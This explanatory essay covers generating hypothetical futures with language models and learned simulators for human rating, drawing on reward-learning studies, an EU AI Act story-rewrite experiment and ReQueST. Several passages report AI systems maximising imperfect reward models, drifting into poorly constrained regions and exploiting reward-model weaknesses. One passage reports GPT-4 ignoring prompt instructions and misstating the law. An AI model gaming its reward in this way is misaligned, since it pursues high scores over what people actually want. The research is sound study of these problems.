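# Generating hypothetical futures with language models and world simulators for people to rate

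## Why people are asked to judge machine-made futures

A machine-made future is a story, simulated run of events or explorable scene that a language model or simulator produces about something that has not happened. A person, called a rater, reads or watches it and answers questions about it, usually on a numbered scale. Some researchers use the answers to train a reward model, a program that estimates, as a number, how much people would approve of a course of events. An AI system can then learn to act in ways that score high. Other researchers give the ratings to people deciding, for instance, whether a proposed law would reduce a harm. This second use is a form of foresight, which *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) distinguishes from prediction. Prediction identifies one likely outcome, while foresight involves describing a range of outcomes and asking which of them people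 would want.

Both uses start from the same difficulty. People show what they want through their actions and choices, but they have only done so in situations that have existed.

### Values that agree until something new happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to show why ordinary experience may not reveal what a person values. A driver can let a train run into the people ahead or turn it onto a side track and hit anyone there. In the common cases, one of the tracks is empty or fewer people stand ahead than on the side track. A learning system that sees only these cases can't tell a consequentialist, who counts the harm, from a deontologist, who holds that turning a train onto someone is wrong in itself. Both would turn the train if three people stood ahead and nobody stood on the side track, and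 both would keep straight on if there were one person ahead and five on the side track. They disagree only when more people stand ahead than on the side track and the side track is not empty. Because that case almost never occurs in ordinary experience, someone has to invent it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalised this underdetermination in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). In their setting, a reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour. They group all possible reward functions by the data they would produce, whether the data are expert demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action. Even infinite data would identify only the group, not which function in it is correct. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same behaviour in the application at hand, a point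 that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats.

The trouble comes when the world changes. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. Demonstrations reveal at most the action's average reward, so a function that gives 10 to A and 0 to B fits them as well as one that gives 0 to A and 10 to B. Now let the action always lead to A. It is worth 10 under one function and 0 under the other, and nothing in the old data favours either. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version: wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one, some reward function that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can assign those actions any expected reward whatever. (The proof needs rewards that depend on where an action ends up, as they do here.)

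Comparisons identify rewards better than demonstrations do. If people compare every possible fragment of behaviour, and their mistakes follow a known pattern, their answers determine the reward for every step except those that cannot occur in the training environment. This exception matters for judging futures, because a future that nobody has lived through may consist largely of such steps.

Reddy and colleagues show the effect of this gap in a small navigation test, with a program in place of the human rater. An agent starts in the lower left corner of a square, close to its goal, while a trap lies in the upper right. Reward models trained only on paths the agent actually took had hardly any examples of the trap, and wrongly extrapolated that moving up and to the right, past the goal, was good. An agent using these models never completed the task when it started in the opposite corner.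 The researchers' own method, ReQueST, collects ratings of imagined positions anywhere in the square, and its reward model learned where the trap was.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, distinguishes underdetermination from what he calls the value generalization problem. Underdetermination concerns behaviour that someone has observed. For example, if Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. The generalization problem concerns outcomes towards which a person has never shown any attitude. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one. The problem grows with the power of the AI system. A system that picks the next song needs to know little about its user, but one that can bring about unprecedented events needs to know how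 people would value them, and there are no precedents from which to estimate this statistically.

His own conclusion is hopeful and suggests that people need not be asked about everything, because a system that knew a person's basic values could work out many of the rest. He is confident, for example, that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as health. On his account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other valued outcomes. Being vaccinated is valuable because it makes flu less likely.

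This seems right for scorpions, and for catastrophes that damage nearly everything people care about. It helps less with the trolley problem. Under both theories, deaths are bad and turning the train would prevent some. The theories differ on whether turning it is wrong in itself, which reasoning about means and ends can't settle. So the futures most worth rating are probably those in which basic values conflict, with obvious disasters a lower priority.

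### From generator to reward model

The generator may be a language model, which writes the future as text, or a learned simulator, often called a world model. To build a learned simulator, researchers record many steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then give the network a starting state and an action, and repeatedly feed its prediction back in with a new action. One such run is called a rollout. Roboticists also use the word for a recorded run of a real robot, as in *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026). A reward model can score each step of a rollout, and the sum of those scores is the score for the whole rollout.

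The generator produces a future, a rater reads or watches it and rates it, and the ratings train a reward model or inform a decision. An error at any step affects every later step.

A generator can give people a skewed set of futures to judge. When Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, asked GPT-4 for stories about the effects of generative AI on well-being, nine in ten of the stories were about mental harm and none were about physical harm. The technology in a story may also never arrive. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, recall that about twenty years ago researchers asked people how they felt about mind-augmenting nanotechnology. Nanotechnology developed in other directions, and the answers are now of little use.

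A generated future may contradict its own earlier events or include too little detail. Rahwan and colleagues warn that raters fill in whatever a description leaves out, some of them from science fiction, so two people reading the same paragraph may be judging different worlds. Richer formats leave less to fill in. The researchers rank the options from text descriptions, through pictures and virtual reality, to staged encounters, such as taking orders from a robot boss that an experimenter secretly controls, and finally to purpose-built habitats that imitate life on Mars. But an elaborate simulation can push the experimenters' vision of the future on the people who are supposed to judge it.

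Present circumstances influence how people rate hypothetical futures. People are bad at predicting their own future feelings, even in familiar situations, and their attitudes change with events. For example, acceptance of care robots rose during the COVID-19 pandemic. *RLHS* (2025) identifies a related weakness in the feedback people give an AI system on the spot, which reflects the outcome they expect and may differ from the one they get. It proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback.

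A rating also depends on what the rater noticed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen, who minds the stove but does not consistently keep the blade away from people. They model a choice between two options as

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R adds up, over all features of an option, the amount of the feature, times how much the person cares about it, times how much attention the person paid to it. If attention to a feature is zero, the feature drops out of the choice. A learner that assumes full attention will then mistake an oversight for indifference. Merker and colleagues have the robot work out which features the teaching neglected, ask about two paths that differ in those features, and tell the person what to look at. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis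 beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with human users, the diagnosis and the explanation each improved what the robot learned.

Reward models also introduce errors. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with identical settings on identical data, and the models gave widely different scores to the same plain answer about who created Superman. Averaging over raters also hides disagreement. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that a model of pooled preferences cannot distinguish a case on which everyone agrees from one that splits people evenly.

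Tian and colleagues compared three current reward models for robots with human judgments of real robot runs. On simple picking and placing, the models ranked pairs of runs the same way people did 72 to 77 per cent of the time. On tool use, agreement fell to 52 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In one video, a robot has to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models keep raising the score. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successes, which is a fair reason to show raters bad futures as well as good ones.

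Small errors in a reward model matter once an AI system learns to maximise it, because the system drifts towards whatever scores high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this drift reaching regions that the preference data barely constrain. Ratings of unfamiliar futures can constrain some of those regions, but even large projects collect only hundreds of thousands of judgments.

When ratings inform a decision, the danger is that they will seem more precise than they are. Rahwan and colleagues fear that officials will focus on a number and forget the uncertainty around it.

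### What a rater may be asked

Training a reward model requires judgments of whether a future is good. Reddy and colleagues used the labels good, unsafe and neutral. In the robot study, evaluators scored each run from 0 to 100 and, for a representative pair, also said which run was better.

To assess a law, Barnett and colleagues asked more detailed questions about harm, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They defined severity as "the condition of being very bad, serious, unpleasant, or harsh", and plausibility as being reasonable to conclude that something may happen. For magnitude they asked, "How many people do you think could be affected", with answers from a small number to most of society. They also asked how far the risk fell on vulnerable groups in particular. They took the definitions from dictionaries and, to avoid steering raters, gave no example of what "extremely severe" would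 look like, so one rater's 4 may not mean the same as another's.

Ratings of severity, magnitude and plausibility can change separately. When GPT-4 rewrote the stories as if a European transparency rule were in force, average severity fell by 0.38 points and magnitude by 0.23, while plausibility fell by only 0.03. A single question about risk would have obscured this difference, because the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Plausibility also differs in kind from the other questions because it concerns what could happen. A reward model trained on plausibility ratings would predict what people find believable, which doesn't show what they want.

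### What planners require, and what machines change

Scenario planners, who prepare organisations for several futures without forecasting any of them, have long had standards for which scenarios are worth reading. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) sets out five standards and illustrates them with a simplified version of a 1972 exercise at the oil company Shell.

- A scenario is plausible if it can happen, which does not mean that it is likely. An oil embargo qualified whatever its odds.
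- It is internally consistent if its parts fit together. A cartel that has broken up cannot keep an embargo in force.
- It is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, so relevance depends on who is reading.
- It is challenging if it upsets what the organisation expects. At Shell that was a future in which present trends simply went on.
- A set of scenarios is differentiated if its members differ in structure and are not variations on one base case.

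When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leadership had already worked through a story of disrupted supply.

The planners' standards suit rating studies fairly well. Planners would keep the trolley case that separates the two moral theories, even though it is improbable. The standard of differentiation needs more care, because a researcher who wants to find out which feature of a future people object to needs two versions of it that differ only in that feature. A good collection therefore needs futures different enough to cover the range of possibilities, as well as pairs that are nearly identical.

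Until recently, people made all of these scenarios by hand. In a typical workshop, experts pick the two most uncertain factors, cross them to get four themes, and write three to five narratives. The experts tend towards futures that feel familiar, and they rarely have the resources to meet again when conditions change. Other researchers have asked laypeople to write the stories, and Barnett and colleagues took their list of 50 kinds of impact from one such study. Fiction also supplies many futures, but Avin (2024) notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that writers have to entertain, that films tend to give AI a robot body, and that nobody holds novelists accountable for misleading forecasts. Some organisations commission hopeful visions. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* project includes a worldbuilding contest from 2022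 and a website from August 2025 with 13 researched AI scenarios.

A program can consider many more futures than a workshop can. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair may or may not be at war, there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations, compared with a workshop's four themes. Polyscene, the planning program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, searches for combinations that a few events could bring about, and an analyst can run it again whenever the news changes.

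Machines also make it easier to produce closely matched pairs of futures. Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story and then rewrite it with the law in force. A simulator allows tighter control, because a researcher can look for two runs that differ in one measured feature, while rewriting a story may change its tone along with the law. People still read no faster than before. In that study, 234 raters spent about 14 minutes each, or about 55 hours in total, on 117 pairs of short stories, with six people judging each pair.

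## Writing short futures with a language model

A short story is probably the easiest kind of future to generate, since a language model can write one in seconds. Getting a set of stories that covers the range of possible harms is harder, and getting two stories that differ in one known respect is harder still. In their study of a European transparency rule, Barnett and colleagues addressed the first problem by using a list of harms that people had already imagined, and the second by having GPT-4 rewrite each story.

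### Starting from a list of harms

The list goes back to a survey that Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) describe in *Anticipating Impacts*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 156 people in EU countries to write a story of about 300 words on harm that generative AI might do to the news environment in five years' time. One third were news consumers, one third content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and one third information technology workers. The survey page blocked pasting to stop people from using a chatbot to write the story. The researchers later dropped 17 stories that showed at least two signs of chatbot use, such as a writing time under twenty minutes or a structure typical of ChatGPT. They also dropped 20 that were off topic, which left 119.

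Two of the researchers then read 30 stories independently, named the harms they found and merged their lists. One of them worked through the remaining stories, adding new harms as they came up, and the whole team settled the final version. The final list groups 50 kinds of impact under ten themes. The well-being theme, for example, covers addiction, damage to reputation, physical harm and mental harm. The list includes only harms that at least one writer thought of, and most of the writers were white and well educated.

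Barnett and colleagues first left out most of this detail, giving GPT-4 only the ten themes and having it write ten stories about each. This produced the nine well-being stories about mental harm, and other themes were just as lopsided. All ten stories about autonomy dealt with machines acting on their own, and none dealt with people disoriented by too much information. Most of the education stories were about students and fake news, and literacy never came up. Trustworthiness was the only theme whose ten stories together covered every impact on the human list.

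Ten stories per theme is a small sample, and a longer run would have turned up more harms. But if a harm appears in only one story in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 stories to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Naming the harm in the prompt takes far fewer stories, so Barnett and colleagues switched to prompting for each of the 50 impacts by name.

Another option was to show raters the human-written stories. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), which reused the GPT-4 stories to get people thinking about remedies, gives a reason to prefer the model's stories: human writers tend to combine several harms, while a prompted model sticks to one. A story about one harm is easier to rate but less realistic, since job losses and bad reporting would probably occur together.

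### The two prompts

The researchers generated three pairs of stories for each impact, 150 in all, using the version of GPT-4 available in February 2024. Each pair began in a fresh session. The first prompt defined a scenario as a short story with a time and place, characters who have goals, and a plot. It named the impact and its theme, defined generative AI, and called for about 300 words set in the United States in 2029. Only the names of the impact and theme changed between prompts.

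Barnett and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to add analysis, state the harm explicitly, suggest a solution or have characters reflect on what the events meant. They reasoned that such commentary might influence the raters.

The second prompt contained the full text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and an instruction to rewrite the story with that law now in force. Under the article, companies whose systems generate synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content was generated or manipulated by AI. Such text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The prompt also repeated the prohibitions and added one against commenting on how well the law works.

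GPT-4 did not follow all of the prompt's instructions. In a pair the researchers print in full, a journalism graduate called Emily notices that an AI news writer reports a thriving job market while her brother can't find work. The rewritten version ends with Emily wondering whether reality is what humans experience or what the AI depicts, which is the kind of reflection the prompt forbids.

The same rewrite contains a more serious error. Emily trusts articles labelled "AI-generated" because she thinks the label means a human has reviewed them, but under Article 50, human review exempts an article from the label. Anyone who rated this pair was therefore judging a rule that is not in Article 50.

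### What GPT-4 could not write

Two authors independently checked whether each story depicted its intended harm. A pair passed if both authors answered "yes", or if one answered "yes" and the other "somewhat". If two of the three pairs for an impact passed, the researchers generated a replacement for the third. If fewer passed, they dropped the impact.

Eleven impacts fell out this way, leaving 39 impacts and 117 pairs:

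- machine autonomy
- freedom of expression, lack of regulation and legal actions
- accountability, attribution, explainability and reframing in the media
- discrimination
- physical harm and damage to reputation

GPT-4 kept writing about anxiety and paranoia when it was asked to write about physical harm. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the four media impacts were too abstract, and that safety training kept the model from writing about discrimination.

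Some of these failures seem to come from the prompt. Machine autonomy failed the check when GPT-4 was explicitly assigned it, yet it had appeared in all ten stories written from the theme of autonomy alone. Damaged reputations turned up in stories about politics and the media. So the model could write about both impacts, but a two-word label may have been too vague to convey what the researchers meant. They suggest defining each impact more explicitly, which seems the obvious first remedy.

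The gaps affect the results. The legal rights theme, for instance, shrank from four impacts to copyright alone, so its average rating covers only copyright disputes. The check also tested only whether the harm was present, so a rewrite that got the law backwards could pass.

### How people rated the pairs

The 234 raters all lived in the United States, and each scored three pairs. For each pair, three people read the original first and three read the rewrite first. Barnett and colleagues tested for an effect of order and found none. However, the raters knew that the second text was a rewritten version of the first, which may have led them to look for a difference, and balancing the order can't prevent that.

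The original stories scored 3.66 for severity on average, before the fall of 0.38 under the law, and 3.94 for plausibility. The raters thought the harms could affect a large part of society (3.79) but were only moderately specific to vulnerable people (3.06). The averages hide large differences between themes:

| Theme | Severity of original | Change in severity with the law | Change in magnitude with the law |
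|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3.78 | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| Autonomy | 3.78 | −0.72 | −0.17 |
| Labour | 3.83 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Political | 4.08 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Well-being | 3.94 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.44 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Media quality | 3.59 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Security | 3.67 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Social cohesion | 3.33 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Education | 3.42 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

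The drops in severity are statistically significant for the themes from legal rights down to media quality, but not for the last three. Ten themes on four scales make 40 tests, and about two of those would be significant by chance. Twelve were significant, so there is a real pattern, though any single borderline result could be due to chance. Results for single impacts are less reliable because each rests on three stories. Fake news was the most severe impact at 4.56, and its severity fell by 0.78 under the law. The severity of media fatigue rose by 0.22, perhaps because readers also have to process the labels, but a change of that size on three stories may well be noise.

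Severity fell in only 40 per cent of cases. In the rest the raters saw no improvement, or saw things get worse.

### What a rewrite holds constant

Barnett and colleagues could have had GPT-4 write one batch of stories without the law and a separate batch with it. The trouble is that stories differ in a hundred ways, and so do raters. Roughly,

rating = the rater's general strictness + how bad the story is anyway + effect of the law + noise.

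When the same person rates both versions of a story, subtracting one rating from the other removes the first two terms. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers scatter, was 1.08 for the severity of the originals, 1.09 for the rewrites and 1.01 for the difference within pairs. If different people had rated unrelated stories, the standard deviation of the differences would have been √(1.08² + 1.09²), or about 1.53. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of this figure, so the unpaired design would have needed about 2.3 times as many ratings for the same precision.

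The subtraction works only if the rewrite changes nothing else, and language models often make other changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE*, a study of reward models. They added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors without being asked, which raised one review's score from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made the reward model appear to penalise opening vowels.

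Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o takes the review that no longer starts with a vowel and rewrites it to start with one again. Like the first rewrite, the second has no typing errors, and in this case both scored −5.6. The researchers then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Over the whole set, this comparison gave an effect close to zero however many errors they had planted, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from the truth as they planted more.

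The same method would suit stories about policy. The generator would add the law to a story and then remove it from the result, and raters would see the two rewrites, not the original. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if unwanted changes are as likely when adding a feature as when removing it, and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect under study. The first condition is doubtful for laws. A model may well describe a calmer, more orderly town when it adds a regulation, and there is no reason to expect the same change when it removes one.

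A placebo would be a useful addition. The researcher could have the model rewrite the story as if an irrelevant law had passed, such as one on the width of parking spaces. The first prompt builds the whole story around one harm, so almost any rewrite may make that harm less prominent, and the placebo would measure by how much. The 2024 design had no such control, so some of the 0.38 may be the effect of rewriting alone.

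### Whose belief the rating measures

Even if the rewrite is perfect and the two stories differ only in the law and its consequences, those consequences are still the ones GPT-4 generated in this study.

One of its stories is about Mary, a reader stuck in a partisan echo chamber. In the rewrite, the label "AI-generated" prompts her to question what she reads, look for articles by humans with opposing arguments and make up her own mind. Rated severity fell by two points. But nothing in Article 50 makes readers look for opposing arguments. GPT-4 added that step, and the raters judged a story in which Mary had already taken it. In another pair, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of a race. In the rewrite, the scandal story carries a label, and its readers all turn to human fact-checkers.

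The fall in severity therefore combines two judgments. The raters judged that a harm is less severe if it is prevented, which is sensible but not very informative. The judgment that labels prevent the harm came from the model, and nobody tested it against how real readers behave.

One reply is that the raters could have marked the rewrites as implausible and rarely did, which is some evidence that the stories were not absurd. But a story in which the law helps a reader can be plausible even if the law helps only one reader in ten. Another reply is that the law does not fix everything in GPT-4's rewrites. They left security and social cohesion about as bad as before, a distinction that a person might also make. That makes the assumptions behind the rewrites more interesting, but they are still assumptions. Kieslich and colleagues had asked their human writers whether a duty to label AI content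 would change their stories, and comparing those answers with GPT-4's rewrites would at least show where the model and the writers differ.

Barnett and colleagues claim to measure only perceived effects, and they recommend the method for brainstorming before anyone pays for an experiment or a pilot scheme. The results are useful for that purpose. An official who sees that labels do not reduce polarisation even in model-written scenarios has a reason to look at other measures first.

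Whether the law in a story would really cause the events described matters little for training a reward model, because the researcher needs to know how bad people find those events. It is essential when the ratings are used to make a decision about the law.

### A worked example

A small case shows where the assumption gets in. It concerns physical harm, the impact that GPT-4 kept turning into anxiety, and it includes the definition that the original prompts lacked. The first prompt might read:

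> Write a fictional story of about 80 words, set in a small town in Ohio in 2031. An AI-written news report leads to physical harm (bodily injury or illness, not fear or distress). Describe only what people do and what happens to them. Do not explain the problem, offer a remedy or let anyone reflect on events.

A suitable story would be:

> The creek rose after midnight. Dana Ruiz opened the county news app, where a program wrote the flood reports, and read that Mill Road was open. She put her two sons in the car. At the second bend she drove into brown water, the engine died, and the current pushed the car against the guard rail. A neighbour pulled them out with his tractor. Dana had broken her wrist, and the younger boy spent two nights in hospital.

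The second prompt tells the model to rewrite the story as if every AI-written news report had to carry a visible label, and to change nothing that does not follow from the label. The strictest rewrite alters one sentence:

> Dana Ruiz opened the county news app and read a report, labeled as AI-written, that Mill Road was open.

Dana drives off as before and breaks her wrist as before. But the model could just as well have gone on like this:

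> She rang the sheriff's office, heard that the road had flooded and took the boys upstairs.

Both versions obey the prompt, and they would get very different ratings. It is better to generate both on purpose and show them to raters along with the original, in random order. After each version the rater answers four questions on a scale from 1 to 5, adapted from the 2024 study:

1. How severe is the harm in this story?
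2. How many people could harm of this kind affect?
3. How plausible is it that this could happen?
4. How specific is the risk to people who are already at greater risk of poor health?

Two further questions, which the 2024 study did not include, follow at the end:

5. Apart from the label and what follows from it, did anything else change between the versions?
6. Out of 100 people in Dana's position, how many would ring the sheriff after seeing the label?

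Question 5 catches untidy rewriting. Question 6 brings into the open the assumption that the generator would otherwise make on its own. If p is the share of people who would act on the label, then

expected severity under the law = p × severity if Dana rings + (1 − p) × severity if she drives.

As an invented example, suppose the flood scores 4.2, the night upstairs scores 1.2, and raters think that 10 people in 100 would ring. The expected severity is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.9, a fall of 0.3. A study that used only the happy rewrite would report a fall of 3. The calculation treats the steps of the scale as equal, and the raters' guess at p may be poor. An experiment with real labels would give a better estimate of p, which the researcher could put into the same formula without collecting new ratings.

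### Newer models and a reversed design

A current model would probably not reverse the meaning of Article 50 as GPT-4 did, but it is less clear whether it would produce the same pattern of results. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It used the same rewriting instructions and some of the old GPT-4 stories with the December 2025 version of o3-mini, a later OpenAI model. A model scored the rewrites, so the study can't show how people would respond to them.

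The paper's printed examples suggest that the rewrites were not much better at changing only the policy. In one original, Jenna, a journalist who has lost her job to AI, glances wearily at an unopened newspaper. The rewrite assumes that publishers now limit their use of AI and strengthen the human element in journalism. Jenna is still out of the newsroom, but the stated cause is now "the shifting demands of the industry", and she lingers over a fresh copy of the paper with a headline in warm, handwritten ink. The rewrite changes the policy, the cause of her misfortune and the mood, so a rater who found it less severe might be responding to any of the three. In another example, a headline recommending pesticide for weight loss still reaches readers with eight measures in force, so o3-mini did not write every policy as a success.

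*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reverses the design by keeping the story fixed and changing the rule. The prompt gives a model two versions of a policy and requests three short fictional cases that comply with the first and violate the second, again without commentary. Because the model doesn't rewrite a story, it can't introduce unintended changes that way, and it doesn't have to guess what a rule would achieve. However, the cases show only what a rule permits, so they are more useful for choosing between two wordings than for deciding whether to have the rule at all.

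### Futures made for discussion

Generated stories can also be useful even if no one scores them. Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) built a program called *The Time Machine* to help people with no training in foresight talk about the future of their field. They tried it in six workshops with 222 participants, including academics, environmentalists, hospital executives and clinicians.

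Participants worked in groups of about four to six. Each group agreed on a hypothesis about the future and picked up to four cards from a deck of 80, each describing a global trend. The program passed the hypothesis and the text of the cards to GPT-4, which returned a narrative and a list of the main challenges it raised. Like the list of 50 impacts, the deck made the model write about something people had chosen. Barnett and colleagues banned commentary like the list of challenges. It can bias ratings, but it also gives a group something to argue with.

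After each of the 198 scenarios, participants answered yes or no to whether it had generated debate and whether it had contributed new ideas. Weighted by the number of scenarios in each workshop, about 77 per cent of answers were yes for debate and 68 per cent for new ideas. The first workshop had the lowest score for debate, at 47 per cent, and the second reached 94 per cent. The researchers had revised the prompt in between, but the participants and topics had also changed. The first workshop had academics discussing health and education, while the second had environmentalists and politicians discussing natural resources, who may debate more readily.

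In the last workshop, clinicians began with an unfavourable prediction about the health system and proposed an intervention, and GPT-4 wrote a scenario in which the intervention went ahead. All 11 scenarios contributed new ideas. Barnett and colleagues did something similar with Article 50, but in the workshop nobody treated the outcome as a measurement. The clinicians could say immediately if GPT-4 was too hopeful about an intervention, and participants in the trials complained of a general optimism about technology. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* describes a similar workshop for the Swedish municipality of Borås, where participants used generative AI to create scenarios about the future of recycling.

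Neither of the Time Machine's questions would help train a reward model. A group can argue about a future for half an hour because it is appealing, awful or nonsensical, and the answer is yes in all three cases.

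## Learning a simulator and asking people to rate what it imagines

Researchers train a learned simulator on steps they have observed in the environment where an AI system will later act, whereas GPT-4 had no record of a new law's effects when it rewrote a story to include that law. With a learned simulator, a program can also search the possible futures for those whose ratings would teach a reward model the most. Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST, their method from the navigation test, around such a search.

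### From recordings to ratings

ReQueST begins without any raters. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers mostly had a program take random actions and recorded what happened. They then fitted a model that gives a probability to any trajectory, written τ, which is a whole sequence of states s and actions a:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The first factor is the chance of starting in a given state. Each later factor is the chance of the next state, given the current state and action.

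Next, a search program looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J measures how useful a rating of τ would be, log p measures how likely τ is according to the simulator, and λ is the realism weight, which sets how much likelihood counts. Ideally, J would be the improvement in the AI system's performance once it had learned from the rating. Nobody can compute that, partly because it depends on where the system will end up working. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler aims in its place, and search for one trajectory per aim in each round:

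- **Uncertainty.** J is high where several reward models, trained on the same ratings from different random starting points, disagree.
- **High predicted reward.** The search finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so that a person can catch undeserved scores.
- **Low predicted reward.** The search finds behaviour that the reward model scores as dangerous, which is rare in ordinary recordings.
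- **Novelty.** J is high for trajectories far from those people have already rated.

A person then labels every step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. The program turns the labels into fixed numbers (10, −1 and 0 in the racing experiment), retrains the reward models on all the labels so far and searches again. The rater can stop once the high-scoring trajectories look good, the low-scoring ones look bad, and the uncertain ones are hard for a person to judge too. The AI system then plans by imagining the results of different actions and choosing the actions that the reward model scores highest.

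The navigation test shows why it helps to search for high predicted reward. At first, ReQueST's reward model wrongly scored the empty upper right corner as good, as the others did. But its search led straight to that corner, the rater labelled it neutral, and later searches converged on the real goal.

### The realism weight

If the search maximised J alone, it would exploit the reward models' weaknesses. Reward models disagree most about inputs unlike anything in their training data, and the easiest such inputs to find are meaningless images. The term λ log p discourages the search from choosing these images by penalising improbable inputs.

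Suppose the search has found two futures. Future A would be very informative but is unlikely, with J = 0.9 and log p = −12. Future B is duller and more ordinary, with J = 0.5 and log p = −4. Their totals depend on λ:

| λ | Future A | Future B | Shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.46 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | either |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | B |

The totals are equal when 0.9 − 12λ = 0.5 − 4λ, so λ = 0.4/8 = 0.05. The rater sees A if λ is below 0.05 and B if it is above. With natural logarithms, a gap of 8 means B is about 3,000 times as likely as A.

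The effect of a given λ, such as 0.05, depends on the scale of J and the length of the futures. Length matters because log p is a sum over steps, whereas the uncertainty score is an average. If all steps are about equally likely, making a future ten times longer has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so anyone who moves from short clips to long histories needs to choose λ again.

At λ = 0, the search may combine states that could never follow one another. In the setting Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the search chooses the actions and the simulator supplies every later state.

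The formula also doesn't distinguish between two reasons a future can have a low log p. Its states may be incomprehensible, or the transitions between them may be impossible. The best λ in an experiment depends largely on which of these is the problem.

### Digits, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using programs in place of human raters. The first task was to classify handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, although the image generator was trained on all ten. An intermediate λ worked best. Searching for uncertainty produced images that were ambiguous but still looked like digits, while searching for novelty produced grainy images of the same few digits. These grainy images helped early on but later wasted labels.

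In the navigation task, which the researchers designed as a sanity check, λ = 0 was best and λ = ∞ failed, as intended. Each query was a single move from the lower left corner. An agent can cover at most a hundredth of the square's side in one step, so under the full constraint (λ = ∞) every query stayed close to that corner, far from the trap. With no constraint (λ = 0), the search could place the agent anywhere, including in the trap. That jump was physically impossible, but its label was still correct, because being in the trap is bad however the agent got there. ReQueST's final reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real trajectories failed 75 per cent of the time.

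In the racing game, where each state is an overhead image of a car on a track, λ = ∞ worked best. Without the constraint, searching for novelty led to the white void beyond the edge of the map. Even a large finite λ gave incomprehensible clips, so the researchers started each clip from a real frame and added further restrictions. Under the full constraint, the clips showed recognisable driving, such as a car taking a bend or leaving the road as fast as it could.

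Reddy and colleagues give two reasons for the racing result. The training and test tracks were alike, so there was little to learn from strange images, and strange images are hard for a rater to interpret. The first reason is convincing. The second is plausible for people, but the experiment had no human raters. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, point out that the game's scoring rules do not apply to imagined frames. They describe the rater in the 2019 study as a model trained on recorded drives. Such a model may mislabel images unlike its training data, and its mistakes may not resemble a person's.

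In a second test on the digit and navigation tasks, Reddy and colleagues kept conditions the same between training and use. ReQueST then did no better than rating real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. So imagined futures are worth the extra effort when the AI system will face conditions that differ from its training.

### Real people, apples and a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with human raters and an agent that had a first-person view of its world. The agent had to eat three apples in an arena by walking up to them. Two were in the open and one was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

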